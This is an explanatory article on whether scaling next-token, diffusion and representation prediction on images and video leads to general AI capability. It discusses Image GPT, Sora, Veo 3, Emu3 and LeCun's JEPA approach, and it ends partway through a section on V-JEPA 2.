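# Whether scaling sequence prediction on images and video leads to general AI capability, as it did for text

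## Sequence prediction and the question about video

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next piece is. Developers train these networks on very large collections of text, and since about 2018 they have increased the network size, the amount of text and the computing power many times over. The resulting models could translate, summarise, answer questions and write programs, although their basic training had only one target, predicting the next piece of text.

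Images and video can also be treated as sequences. A video is a series of frames in a fixed order, and an image is a grid of small regions that software can read row by row. Researchers have therefore asked whether a network that learns to predict images and video, at a scale comparable to that of language models, would gain similarly broad abilities. A model that only made attractive clips would be a good product, but it would lack the breadth needed to be the visual counterpart of a language model.

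### Next-token prediction in text

Software first cuts text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Take the sentence "The glass fell and broke" and let every word be one token. The model reads "The" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Then it reads "The glass" and does the same again, and so on to the end. Suppose (the figures are invented) that it gives the words that really follow these probabilities: 0.002 for "glass", 0.02 for "fell", 0.15 for "and", 0.60 for "broke". Training scores those probabilities with the cross-entropy loss:

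L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and the upright bar means "given". With natural logarithms, the four predictions contribute 6.2, 3.9, 1.9 and 0.5, an average of 3.1. If the sentence had ended in "sang", with a probability of 0.0001, the last term would have been 9.2. A training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss, and repeats this across the whole collection. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the probability of the full sentence, so a lower loss means the model assigns a higher probability to the training text as a whole.

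To write text, software draws a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This is called autoregressive generation, in which each part is conditioned on the parts already produced. Researchers track progress by the validation loss, which is the loss on text kept out of training.

There is no complete theory of why so narrow an objective yielded so many skills, but the usual explanation starts from the variety of the text. Text from the web includes worked sums, French sentences beside their English translations, computer programs followed by their output, and detective stories that name the murderer on the last page. A model can lower its loss a little by tracking spelling and grammar, but lowering it further requires something that functions as arithmetic, translation or knowledge of who did what. No one has to label the examples, because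 the token the model must predict is already in the text.

Another advantage of text is that people also use it to set tasks. Anyone can write a question as the beginning of a document, and the answer is then the likely continuation. OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated this in 2020. Given a few examples of a task in the prompt, it could often handle new cases with no further training. Video has no equally obvious way to pose a question, and part of the later research consists of finding one.

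### Turning images and video into sequences

Researchers have to choose the units of video, because it doesn't come divided into words as text does. The simplest choice is to cut each frame into small squares, called patches, and treat each patch as a token. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and New York University, tried this among other options. It used frames of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, which gives 256 patches per frame. Each patch is a list of 588 numbers, made up of a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel.

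A patch of 588 colour values has too many possible settings for a vocabulary to list them all. Discrete codes avoid this problem by using a learned codebook with a limited number of entries. An encoder network compresses each small region and replaces the result with the number of the closest entry, and a decoder network turns these numbers back into pictures. The video becomes a sequence of whole numbers, which a language model can process with almost no change to its architecture. However, encoding discards any detail the codebook cannot represent, so that detail never reaches the predictor.

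The alternative is to keep the encoder's output as a list of real numbers, called a continuous latent. Most video generators get their latents from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. Latents can also come from an encoder trained to recognise content, such as Google's SigLIP 2. Tong and colleagues found that SigLIP 2 beat the VAEs they tried at both answering questions about images and generating them, although many researchers had assumed that generation needs a VAE. However, SigLIP 2 learned from images paired with text, so language has already shaped any "visual" model that uses it.

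The word "token" usually means a continuous vector in papers on video understanding, but often means a codebook number in papers on autoregressive generation, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey of the field (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

How long is a video in tokens? Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Emu3*, described a model that handles text, images and video purely by next-token prediction, and their tokenizer makes the sum easy. It turns four consecutive frames of 512 by 512 pixels into 4,096 codes from a codebook of 32,768 entries. Each code stands for a block of eight by eight pixels across four frames. For ten seconds at 24 frames per second:

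- 10 × 24 = 240 frames
- 240 ÷ 4 = 60 groups of frames
- 60 × 4,096 = 245,760 tokens

A text of that length would run to about 180,000 words, or two ordinary novels, at the common rule of thumb of three quarters of an English word per token. The codes already take up roughly one four-hundredth of the space of the raw clip, which holds about 189 million colour values. Emu3 could attend to at most 131,072 tokens at once, or a little over five seconds of such video, and the clips it natively generates are five seconds long.

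Other choices give very different counts. Tong and colleagues sampled video at one frame per second, which gives 2,560 raw patches for the same ten seconds. Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, sampled one frame every five seconds. Their totals imply about 576 tokens per frame, or about 1,150 for the clip, less than a two-hundredth of the Emu3 figure. Commercial systems vary too. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* lists a maximum clip of ten seconds and a maximum output of 57,920 tokens. If a full clip uses the whole allowance, that is under a quarter of Emu3's count, despite the higher resolution. The number of video tokens a model was trained on therefore means little without the frame rate and the tokenizer.

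### Three training objectives

With discrete codes, the text objective carries over directly. Write z₁, z₂ and so on for the codes in order, and c for any accompanying condition, such as a caption:

L = −Σᵢ log p(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, c)

Emu3 is trained to predict the next visual token. A model that spread its probability evenly over Emu3's codebook would have a loss of 10.4 nats per code, and training lowers the loss from there. Wang and colleagues put the caption before the video in most training sequences, so that the model learned to generate video from a description. In some sequences they put the caption last, so that the same objective taught the model to describe video. They also halved the weight of the loss on visual tokens to keep it from dominating the loss on text. The successor, *Emu3.5* (2025), followed the language-model approach even more closely. It was pretrained on over ten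 trillion tokens, mostly from the frames and transcripts of internet videos, and then trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

Continuous latents have no vocabulary, so there is no list of options over which to spread probabilities. Flow matching deals with this by teaching the model to turn noise into data. Let z₀ be the latent of a real clip, ε a latent of the same size filled with random noise, and k a number between 0 and 1. Training mixes the two,

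zₖ = (1 − k)·z₀ + k·ε

and asks the model v to predict the direction from the clip to the noise:

L = E ‖v(zₖ, k, c) − (ε − z₀)‖²

The E stands for an average over clips, noise samples and values of k. For example, if the true value is 2, the noise is −1 and k is 0.25, the mixture is 1.25 and the correct direction is −3. Moving against that direction for the remaining 0.25 gives 1.25 + 0.75 = 2, the true value. Generation has no true value to start from, so the sampler begins at pure noise, where k is 1, and repeatedly uses the model to predict a direction and takes a small step against it. Tong and colleagues used 25 steps. Diffusion, an older and closely related method, typically trains the network to predict the noise, and both methods can use the same network designs.

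The remaining objective drops the picture altogether. A model reads the representations v₁ to vᵢ that an encoder has computed from the video so far and outputs a guess v̂ᵢ₊₁ at the next one. Hwang and colleagues score the guess by its cosine distance from the real representation:

L = average over i of [1 − cos(v̂ᵢ₊₁, sg(vᵢ₊₁))]

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that the training algorithm treats the target as fixed. Without it, training could lower the loss by moving the targets towards the predictions, in the worst case until every frame had the same representation and the task became trivial. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, belong to this family. Their advocates consider it an advantage that the model does not have to account for every pixel.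 Such a model needs an added decoder to produce video.

The three losses cannot be compared with one another because they measure different things. Cross-entropy measures how much probability the model assigns to the correct token, flow matching uses a squared error, and the representation loss measures the angle between vectors whose meaning depends on the encoder. Even two cross-entropy losses are hard to compare if the tokenizers differ.

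The objectives can also be combined. Tong and colleagues trained one network with a cross-entropy loss on text and a flow-matching loss on frames, weighted one to three. The network generated frames autoregressively, conditioning each on earlier frames but not later ones, and used flow matching to produce each whole frame from noise.

### How close the likeness to GPT is

Most leading video generators use diffusion or flow matching rather than next-token prediction. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* calls diffusion "the de facto standard approach" for image, audio and video models, and describes Veo 3 as a transformer, the network design also used in language models, that removes noise from video and audio latents together. *RhymeFlow* (2026) describes diffusion transformers as the dominant architecture and names Wan 2.1, HunyuanVideo, Sora and Kling among its examples. *AttentionBender* (2026)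 finds diffusion dominant in both commercial and open systems. The table of video generators in the survey by Wu and colleagues lists many more entries under diffusion and flow matching than under token prediction.

Speed is probably part of the reason. With Emu3's tokenizer, a ten-second clip would require 245,760 predictions, one after another. A diffusion model works on all parts of the clip at once and needs tens or hundreds of passes, though *RhymeFlow* points out that each pass takes a lot of computation, because comparing every token with every other takes computation that grows with the square of the number of tokens. Errors also matter, because an autoregressive model has to build on its own earlier mistakes.

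Still, token prediction remains viable for video. Wang and colleagues compared Emu3 with thirteen other text-to-video models on VBench, a standard test of video quality. Emu3 was the only autoregressive model, and it came fifth. InfinityStar, a later autoregressive generator that Wu and colleagues discuss, produced 720p video with about one thirtieth of the delay of a large Wan model, according to its developers' own measurements. The method behind some recent systems is not public. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a transformer trained on audio, video, images and text, but does not give the training objective.

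Standard diffusion also differs from GPT in that it denoises the whole clip together, so the first second of video can depend on the last. It predicts the future only when a user fixes the opening frame and leaves the rest open. Like GPT, though, it is pretrained, meaning that the first and largest stage of training uses broad data and a single generative objective, without a particular task in mind. The scale is becoming similar too. *MAGI-2* (2026), from Sand.ai, announced a video generator with 480 billion parameters, of which about 28 billion are active at a time, and four trillion tokens of pretraining data. It is therefore fair to ask whether GPT's recipe works for video if the recipe means broad generative pretraining, but most of the best-known video models have not tested it if it means strict next-token prediction.

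Visual pretraining is also rarely purely visual. Google's Gemini models wrote captions for Veo 3's training data. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4V to start their captioning, and discarded clips with a lot of visible text or with too little or too much motion. When a video model shows an unexpected skill, some of that skill may therefore have come from language models through the captions, rather than from the frames alone.

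### Four questions that experiments can answer

"General capability" is too loose a phrase to test. It helps to break it into questions on which measurements could come out either way.

- Does the loss fall predictably? In text, validation loss falls along smooth curves as models, data and computation grow. The fitted formulas, usually power laws, are known as scaling laws. They let a laboratory forecast a large training run from small ones and find the compute-optimal split, the division between model size and data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. For video one can ask whether such curves exist and how far they hold.
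- Do visual tasks become solvable without training on them? The term for this is zero-shot performance. A Google DeepMind study of Veo 3 made it a live question for video generators.
- Does reasoning improve? A video model might work through a maze in successive frames, much as a language model writes out its steps, a procedure that goes by the name chain-of-frames. Or training on video might make a language model better at problems posed in words.
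- Does control of robots improve? Many robot controllers start from a pretrained model of images and text, and are known as vision-language-action models. World-action models start from a video or world model instead, a world model being one that predicts how its surroundings will change, often in response to an action. If video prediction teaches something general about the physical world, the second kind should need fewer robot demonstrations or cope better with unfamiliar objects.

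A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. For example, loss can fall for a long time because textures are getting sharper, which does not help a robot arm find a handle. Wu and colleagues make a related distinction when they rank evidence about video models in four levels, from lowest to highest: plausible output, faithfulness to the given conditions, a consistent state of the world, and usefulness for decisions. Claims about general capability need evidence from the upper levels, but attractive clips show only that the output is plausible.

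By December 2026 the strongest text models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. These abilities came only partly from next-token prediction. Wu and colleagues list the stages that now follow pretraining: instruction tuning on examples of good answers, then training on feedback from people or other models, then training on verifiable rewards. In the last stage, a form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Much of the gain in mathematics and programming since 2024 came from this stage. A mid-training stage on additional broad data may also come between pretraining and these later stages. Hwang and colleagues added their video at that stage.

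It is debatable how much of a model's capability comes from pretraining. Tong and colleagues hold that a model acquires its core capabilities largely in pretraining, and this fits with the success of reinforcement learning, which can only reward a correct solution if the model sometimes produces one. Either way, comparisons between language models and video models should match their stages of training. Later training has often had a different aim for video models than for language models. For Emu3, Wang and colleagues had three people judge each set of sample images for visual appeal and fit to the prompt, then trained the model towards the preferred images. Human ratings rose, while several automatic scores fell a little. This kind of training is unlikely to do for video models what training on checked proofs and programs did for language models. A video generator fresh from pretraining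 is therefore better compared with GPT-3 as it stood in 2020 than with a reasoning model of late 2026, which has been through several stages of training.

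## The view that one recipe works for every kind of data

In 2020, the year of GPT-3, OpenAI also trained a GPT on images. OpenAI's *Image GPT* called generative sequence modelling "a universal unsupervised learning algorithm", where "unsupervised" means that training needs no labels from people. The reasoning was that any kind of data can be written as a sequence of bytes, and a transformer can learn to predict any sequence, so nobody has to design a new network for each kind. On this view, language models succeeded because of the recipe (broad data, a predictive objective and scale), and text was only the first kind of data on which developers tried it at large scale.

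### The argument in steps

No single publication sets out the whole argument, but those that defend the view share a line of reasoning:

1. A model in training gains from any structure that lowers its prediction error, whether or not anyone has named or labelled that structure.
2. Video is full of such structure. What the next frame looks like depends on how things fall and collide, where they stand in relation to the camera, what the people in the shot are trying to do, and what has just caused what.
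3. A large enough predictor with enough video must therefore learn physics, geometry, goals and causes, because it cannot otherwise keep lowering its error.
4. A user can then direct that general predictor to a particular task with a prompt, and does not have to train a new model.

If a video shows a cup sliding towards the edge of a table, a model that has learned only colours and textures has no basis for predicting that the cup will drop rather than hang in the air. A model that has learned something that functions as gravity gives the drop a high probability, so its loss is lower.

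There is some mathematics behind this. The expected cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

E[L] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Here p is the true distribution of video and q is the model's. The entropy H(p) is the unpredictability of the video itself, which no model can remove. The divergence KL(p‖q) is the extra loss from the model's mistakes, and it reaches zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. So a perfect predictor would capture every regularity in the data. However, real models are never perfect, and we cannot tell from the formula which regularities an imperfect one will miss.

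### What prediction alone has taught

Image GPT was a fairly direct test of whether predicting pixels teaches a network about anything else. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues reused the network design of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, almost unchanged. They shrank each picture to between 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels, replaced each pixel's colour with the nearest of 512 colours in a fixed palette, and read the pixels row by row. The smallest pictures became sequences of 1,024 tokens. The network had no built-in information about which pixels lay above or below one another, so it had to learn the two-dimensional layout from the data. The researchers trained three models, with 76 million, 455 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on ImageNet photographs without their labels, and a fourth, with 6.8 billion, on those photographs plus 100 million images from the web.

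Chen and colleagues used linear probes to test what the networks had learned. They froze a network, took the numbers one of its layers computed for each image, and fitted a linear classifier to them. Such a classifier is too simple to learn what a cat looks like on its own, so if it does well, the network must already have separated cats from dogs. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 96.3% accuracy. SimCLR, a leading method for learning from unlabelled images, reached 95.3%, and a conventional network trained on ImageNet's labels reached 94.0%. On ImageNet, where low resolution was a handicap, the largest model reached 72.0%, compared with SimCLR's 76.5%.

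Probe accuracy rose as the prediction loss fell, both during training and from smaller models to larger ones. At the lowest resolution, the three smaller models scored 41.9%, 54.5% and 60.3% on ImageNet, from smallest to largest. The best features came from the middle layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network first gathers information about the whole picture, then uses it in the later layers to predict the next pixel.

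This is decent evidence that pixel prediction can teach a network about kinds of objects, but it took far more computation than other methods. OpenAI estimated that training the 1.4-billion-parameter model took roughly 2,500 days' worth of work on a single V100 graphics processor, against roughly 70 for MoCo, which had similar accuracy. MoCo and SimCLR are contrastive methods. They train a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of one picture, and different representations to different pictures, so they don't have to predict pixels. They also use convolutional networks, whose design already assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together. Image GPT gave up both advantages, and its transformer compared every token with every other. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels would have made 150,528 tokens, 147 times as many as the smallest pictures, and required about 21,600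 times as many comparisons. OpenAI said it was using computation in place of hand-coded knowledge, and acknowledged that the method needed too much computation for practical use.

Researchers could not give Image GPT instructions. It could complete half a picture, but they had to train a classifier before they could use it to classify one. OpenAI suggested that text was probably easier because it already contains examples of the tasks, such as questions followed by answers, while images rarely come with labels.

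The claims were much larger by the time OpenAI described its video generator Sora in *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024). Sora uses diffusion, but OpenAI compared it to language models because it uses patches, small blocks of compressed video that extend over space and time, as they use text tokens. With more training computation, samples from the same prompt and starting noise improved markedly. In clips from the largest model, objects kept their shape as the camera moved around them, people who left the view often looked the same when they returned, and a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas. OpenAI had built in no rules about objects or three-dimensional space. It called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale" and concluded that further scaling was a promising path to capable simulators of the physical and digital world. In its announcement of Sora, OpenAI called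 the ability to understand and simulate the real world "an important milestone for achieving AGI", or artificial general intelligence.

The evidence for this was a collection of clips, without measurements. OpenAI withheld the details of the model, so outsiders could not separate the effect of scale from that of other factors, such as the highly descriptive captions that a captioning model wrote for every training video. OpenAI did acknowledge that glass did not shatter properly and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. It reported both successes and failures with eating. In one clip a man leaves bite marks in a burger, but in others the food does not change as it should. Because the model gets bites right only some of the time, it has probably learned what eating tends to look like rather than the rule that eaten food is gone.

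### Prompts as a way to set tasks

A general system has to accept tasks as well as the requests for scenes that people gave Sora. In *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) proposed video as the medium for those tasks. They expect video generators to do for the physical world what language models have done for the digital one. They think text leaves out too much, and give the example of teaching someone to tie a knot using only words. In their account, language models succeeded partly because text both holds knowledge and lets people pose problems and get answers, and video could do the same.

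In their notation a video generator estimates p(x | c), the probability of a clip x given a condition c. Changing the condition changes the task:

- If c is a sentence, the model makes a clip to order, as Sora does.
- If c is an opening frame and an instruction, the clip is a visual plan for carrying out the instruction in that scene.
- If c is the present frame and an action, the next frame is a forecast of what the action will do, and the generator functions as a simulator.
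- If c is a few photographs, each followed by a map of the distances in it, and then a new photograph, the right continuation is the new photograph's distance map. This is how GPT-3 took its examples, but in pictures.

As a small demonstration, Yang and colleagues also trained a transformer on recordings of people playing Minecraft. They put codes for the frames and the player's actions in one sequence, and the transformer learned to predict all of it. With the same training objective, the model learns to predict the next frame after an action, like a simulator, and the next action after a frame, like a player.

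This shows that many tasks can be framed as video prediction, but not that one general model can do them, because most of the examples come from separate models, each trained for its own domain. When Yang and colleagues asked a video generator how-to questions, the frames were too generic to answer them fully. Video is also a less convenient output than text. A computer can run a program written by a language model, but a robot needs another model to work out the motor commands from the video frames.

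A test with a single general model came the next year. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, gave Google's Veo 3 an opening image and a written instruction, with no further training, and found that it could do a wide range of visual tasks at least some of the time. They set out the likeness to language models part by part:

| | Language models | Video models |
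|---|---|---|
| Objective | Generate or continue text | Generate or continue video |
| Data | Text on the scale of the web | Video on the scale of the web |
| How a user sets a task | A written prompt, in place of training for that task | An opening image and a written prompt, in place of training for that task |
| Effect on the field | One model replaced most separate systems for translation, summarising and answering questions | One model would replace most separate systems for finding edges, outlining objects and similar jobs |

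The rows are not equally well supported. The objectives are only broadly alike, since Veo 3 removes noise and does not predict tokens in order. The similarity in prompting is real, but it is partly due to a language model that rewrites each prompt in the public version of Veo. Wiedemer and colleagues treat the rewriter and the generator as one system, and checked that a language model alone could not reliably solve several key tasks from the image. The last row is a forecast. Specialised systems still did better on many tasks in 2025, but Wiedemer and colleagues expect video models to displace most of them once the video models are cheap and reliable enough. They call this a possible "GPT-3 moment for vision".

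The claim is also narrower than OpenAI's. Wiedemer and colleagues predict general-purpose understanding of vision, but do not say that it would amount to general intelligence. General ability in language turned out to include law, mathematics and programming because people write about all of them, but general ability in vision might include much less.

### One transformer for text, images and video

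Sora and Veo 3 test the recipe only loosely. The purest test so far is Emu3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, because it keeps GPT's objective of predicting the next token. *Emu3*, a 2024 preprint that preceded a 2026 version in *Nature*, describes a single transformer with eight billion parameters. The model uses the design of Meta's Llama 2, an ordinary language model, with a vocabulary large enough to include the visual codes. The developers trained it from scratch rather than starting from a language model, and did not attach a diffusion model or an encoder such as CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. They first trained it on text and images, in sequences of up to 5,120 tokens, then added video and raised the limit to 131,072.

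Emu3's results were good for a model of its size and date. Three judges compared images for each of 100 prompts and scored Emu3 above SDXL, a well-known diffusion model, and about level with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. On GenEval, which checks whether an image contains what the prompt describes, Emu3 scored 0.66 after another model had expanded the short prompts. SDXL scored 0.55 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.74.

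For questions about images, the natural comparison was with LLaVA-1.6, which joins a pretrained language model to a CLIP encoder. Emu3 scored higher on a test of reading text in images (687 points to 532) and on SEED-Bench, a broad test of image understanding (68.2% to 64.7%). It scored lower on MMMU, which consists of college-level exam questions (31.6% to 35.1%), and on MMBench, another broad test (58.5% to 67.4%). Perhaps the exam questions required knowledge that LLaVA-1.6 had from its language model.

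Emu3's video clips had more movement than those of any of the thirteen diffusion models it was compared with, but they were the least likely to show the human action named in the prompt. Emu3 could also predict the next two seconds of a video from the previous two, though the evidence for this is a set of unscored examples.

So next-token prediction can compete with methods designed for images and video, which many researchers had doubted. It is less clear whether it makes a model general. After pretraining, the developers tuned Emu3 for generation with a loss on visual tokens only, and for answering questions with a loss on text only. GPT-3 was striking because it needed no such tuning. The main results also don't compare Emu3 with an otherwise identical model that had seen no video, so they don't show whether learning to predict video made Emu3 better at anything else.

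Emu3.5 is much larger, with 34.1 billion parameters. Frames and transcripts from some 63 million internet videos, about 790 years of footage, made up more than half of its training mixture. During the main stage of pretraining, validation loss fell steadily on all nine held-out sets, some of them unlike the training data. According to *Emu3.5*, the model matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at generating and editing images, and an automatic judge rated it higher on tasks that mix images and text, such as illustrated instructions.

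This model is a less clean test of the view than its predecessor, though. The developers started from Qwen3, an existing language model, so any skill at reasoning may have come from there. They also kept an average of only 0.27 video frames per second, or about one every four seconds. A glass can fall off a table and break between two frames. The training data therefore mostly shows separate moments, with commentary. When a user wants a video, a separate diffusion model generates the motion between frames.

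The developers also compromised on next-token prediction to generate images faster. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes about 4,000 tokens, which is slow to produce one at a time. After training the model with next-token prediction, they adapted it to refine all the tokens of an image in parallel, and they report that this made image generation about 20 times as fast with no loss of quality.

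### Must a large predictor learn the structure?

The weak point of the argument is its claim about what a model "must" learn. A perfect predictor would have to learn everything predictable in its data, but a model with limited size and training budget learns what lowers the loss most for the capacity it takes up. It may therefore use capacity for texture that it could have used for physics.

A rough calculation suggests that training on video would, for a long time, favour better prediction of textures over learning that objects persist. Suppose a ball rolls behind a sofa and is about to come out at the other end. A model that has not learned that objects persist gives the ball's return a probability of one half, and a model that has learned it gives nearly one. Learning this lowers the loss by log 2, or about 0.7 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). With Emu3's tokenizer,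 four frames make 4,096 codes. If the average loss is 5 nats per code (an invented figure), the total is 20,480 nats, and predicting the carpet and upholstery one per cent better lowers it by about 205.

Text has rare and valuable tokens too, such as the murderer's name in a detective novel, and language models still got better at predicting them. But text also has passages where the structure is almost all there is to learn. In a list of sums, the numbers in each new sum are unpredictable, so a model lowers its loss mainly by getting the answers right. It is harder to think of ordinary footage with so little else to predict.

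Yang and colleagues, who support this view, suggest that objects vanish or pop up in generated video partly because they are small, and so often carry less weight in the loss than the background. They also suspect that high-resolution video contains detail too fine for people to see, and that a model generalises worse when it concentrates on this detail.

A model also cannot learn structure that its data lacks. Yang and colleagues point out that people post what other people want to watch, which seldom includes hours of flowing water or a particular make of robot folding clothes. Even plentiful footage can lack information about causes. One large collection has over 300,000 hours of Minecraft play but no record of what the players pressed, so a model has to guess which changes on the screen the player caused.

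The natural reply is that once a model predicts textures such as upholstery about as well as possible, most of the loss it can still remove lies in how things move and why. Image GPT's results fit this, since probes showed that its features kept improving as the loss fell. Wiedemer and colleagues argue that GPT-3 also seemed too expensive to deploy and did worse than specialised models on many tasks, but that neither problem held language models back for long. They cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. They regard Veo 3's scores as a lower bound, because a better prompt or opening image might raise them and because the model has not had the later training that made language models so much more useful.

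The point about GPT-3 is fair, and it is a reason to be cautious about dismissing video models because they are costly and unreliable now. The price estimate is less helpful because it covers running language models, not training video models on enough data to learn physics. The scores are correctly called a lower bound, but then no failure could count against the view. A better test would compare models that differ only in scale. Wiedemer and colleagues compare two commercial releases, Veo 2 and Veo 3, and the large improvement between them could come as much from better data or captions as from size.

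Everyone discussed so far accepts that the model should predict the images themselves, and disagrees only about how much scale that will take. Yann LeCun, the view's best-known critic, rejects predicting the images because so much of the detail in a video is impossible to predict.

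## The view that models should predict representations, not pixels

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving software needs enormous numbers of examples. He thinks this is because the teenager already has a model of how the world works, acquired mostly by watching. He wants machines to learn from video in the same way. They should predict an abstract description of what comes next, rather than the video itself, so that they can leave out whatever is unpredictable or irrelevant.

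LeCun was a senior scientist at Meta when he wrote the paper. He left in 2025 to start AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop this approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

### Leaves behind a passing car

Language models give every possible next token a probability. LeCun argues that this method doesn't work for video, because nobody can list all possible next frames. Many of the details that differ between those frames are also unpredictable, such as the texture of a carpet, the ripples on a pond or the leaves moving in the wind.

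Suppose a fixed camera films a road with trees behind it (the figures are invented). The frame has 100 patches, and each is either dark (0) or light (1). Ninety show leaves, which flicker at random. The other ten show the road, which is light except where a dark car covers one patch. The car moves one patch to the right in every frame. A model is trained to predict the next frame by minimizing squared error.

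The best single guess for a leaf patch is 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the loss whatever the leaf does, so the ninety leaf patches add 22.5. A model that has learned how the car moves makes no error on the road, so its total loss is 22.5. A model that leaves the car where it was gets two patches wrong, the one the car has left and the one it has entered, which adds 2 and brings its total to 24.5. Learning how the car moves therefore removes only 8% of the loss. Both models predict an even grey where the leaves should be. Early video predictors produced blurry pictures for this reason, and LeCun (2026) still illustrates the problem with results from 2016 in *World Models*, the slides of a lecture at Brown University.

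If an encoder reduces each frame to one number, the car's position, the right prediction is the old position plus one. The whole loss then depends on whether the model has learned this rule.

However, the leaves compete with the car only if they are partly predictable. If they were random, a pixel model would soon learn to guess 0.5, the remaining error of 22.5 would be fixed, and only the car would be left to learn. Real leaves are partly predictable because branches sway and gusts cross a tree from one side to the other. A model that cut its error on the leaves by a tenth would reduce its total error by 2.25, slightly more than it would by learning to predict the car, and would probably need a lot of capacity to do so. The upholstery in the earlier example of the ball behind the sofa is also slightly predictable detail of this kind.

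Diffusion models avoid blurry predictions by sampling one plausible arrangement of leaves instead of averaging over all of them. LeCun objects that they still have to generate the leaves. A generative model can use its random input to determine unpredictable details, but it cannot leave those details out of its output.

By 2026 LeCun was putting this more strongly, with slides stating that token-based generative models "simply do not work" on continuous, noisy data. This is wrong if "work" means producing good video, since Emu3 does that with tokens. It is more defensible if the aim is a world model that a machine can use to plan its actions, because realistic-looking leaves don't help with planning. LeCun called for such a model in the lecture, according to Brown University.

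In the 2022 paper, LeCun also argued against scaling up token prediction because such models can reason only in very limited ways and it is "essentially impossible" to give them a goal as they run. This argument has not held up well. People now routinely give language models goals in prompts, and LeCun acknowledges in his slides that AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad. His case is now mainly about the physical world.

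### How a JEPA learns

LeCun's proposed design is the JEPA. The best-known version for video is Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained as follows:

1. Software cuts a clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, and removes some of them.
2. An encoder network reads the remaining blocks and outputs a list of numbers, the representation, for each.
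3. A predictor network takes these representations, along with markers for the positions of the missing blocks, and guesses the missing representations.
4. A target encoder reads the complete clip and computes the representations that the predictor should have produced.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

In symbols, the loss is

L = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

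where x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the complete clip, Δ stands for the position markers, E is the encoder, P the predictor and Ē the target encoder. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences, and sg is again the stop-gradient. The missing blocks can come from any part of the clip, so the task is closer to filling gaps than to forecasting.

Collapse is the trivial solution in which every input gets the same representation. V-JEPA 2 avoids it partly through the stop-gradient and partly by making the target encoder a slowly updated copy of the encoder. After each training step, the target encoder's parameters move a small fraction of the way towards the encoder's, so the targets cannot simply follow the latest predictions. These methods work in practice but don't rule out collapse, because a constant output would still get a perfect score.

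LeCun prefers methods that penalise collapse directly. VICReg, for example, adds a penalty if any number in the representation varies too little across many inputs, so a constant output gets the highest penalty. It adds another if two of the numbers tend to rise and fall together, because they would then duplicate information. A newer method in LeCun's slides, SIGReg, pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction, which also rules out a constant output.

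There is a further difficulty, because some things are hard to predict and still matter. A car approaching a fork may go left or right, and a driver behind it needs to allow for both. LeCun's design gives the predictor an extra variable z for such cases:

F(x, y) = min over z of D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

Here s_x and s_y are the representations of the scene before and after the fork, and D measures the distance between the predicted representation and s_y. The predictor might output a scene where the car goes left when z is 0 and right when z is 1. The loss counts only the prediction closer to s_y. The variable z has to carry very little information, since otherwise it could contain the answer.

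V-JEPA 2 has no variable that would let it predict more than one outcome. *VJEPA* (2026), which proposes a probabilistic alternative despite its nearly identical name, notes that the original V-JEPA also made a single, deterministic prediction. At a fork in the road, the best single prediction may lie between the two branches, which is the same averaging problem that blurs pixel predictions.

### What V-JEPA 2 learned from video

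Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images, without captions or labels. Its largest encoder has about one billion parameters. To test the encoder, they froze it and trained a small network on top for each task. These networks are a more powerful version of the linear probes used on Image GPT.

The encoder was particularly good at recognising motion. On Something-Something v2, which tests whether a model can recognise what people are doing with objects in short clips, V-JEPA 2 scored 75.3%, and 77.3% with longer clips at a higher resolution. InternVideo2, a video encoder that learned mainly by matching video with text, scored 69.7%, and SigLIP 2 scored 49.9%. SigLIP 2 was better at recognising objects in ImageNet photographs, scoring 88.0% to V-JEPA 2's 85.1%.

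In another test, models had to predict from cooking videos what the cook would do one second later, out of 3,568 possible actions. The correct action was among V-JEPA 2's top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action. The previous best system, which used a language model and had eight billion parameters, scored 27.6%. V-JEPA 2's accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

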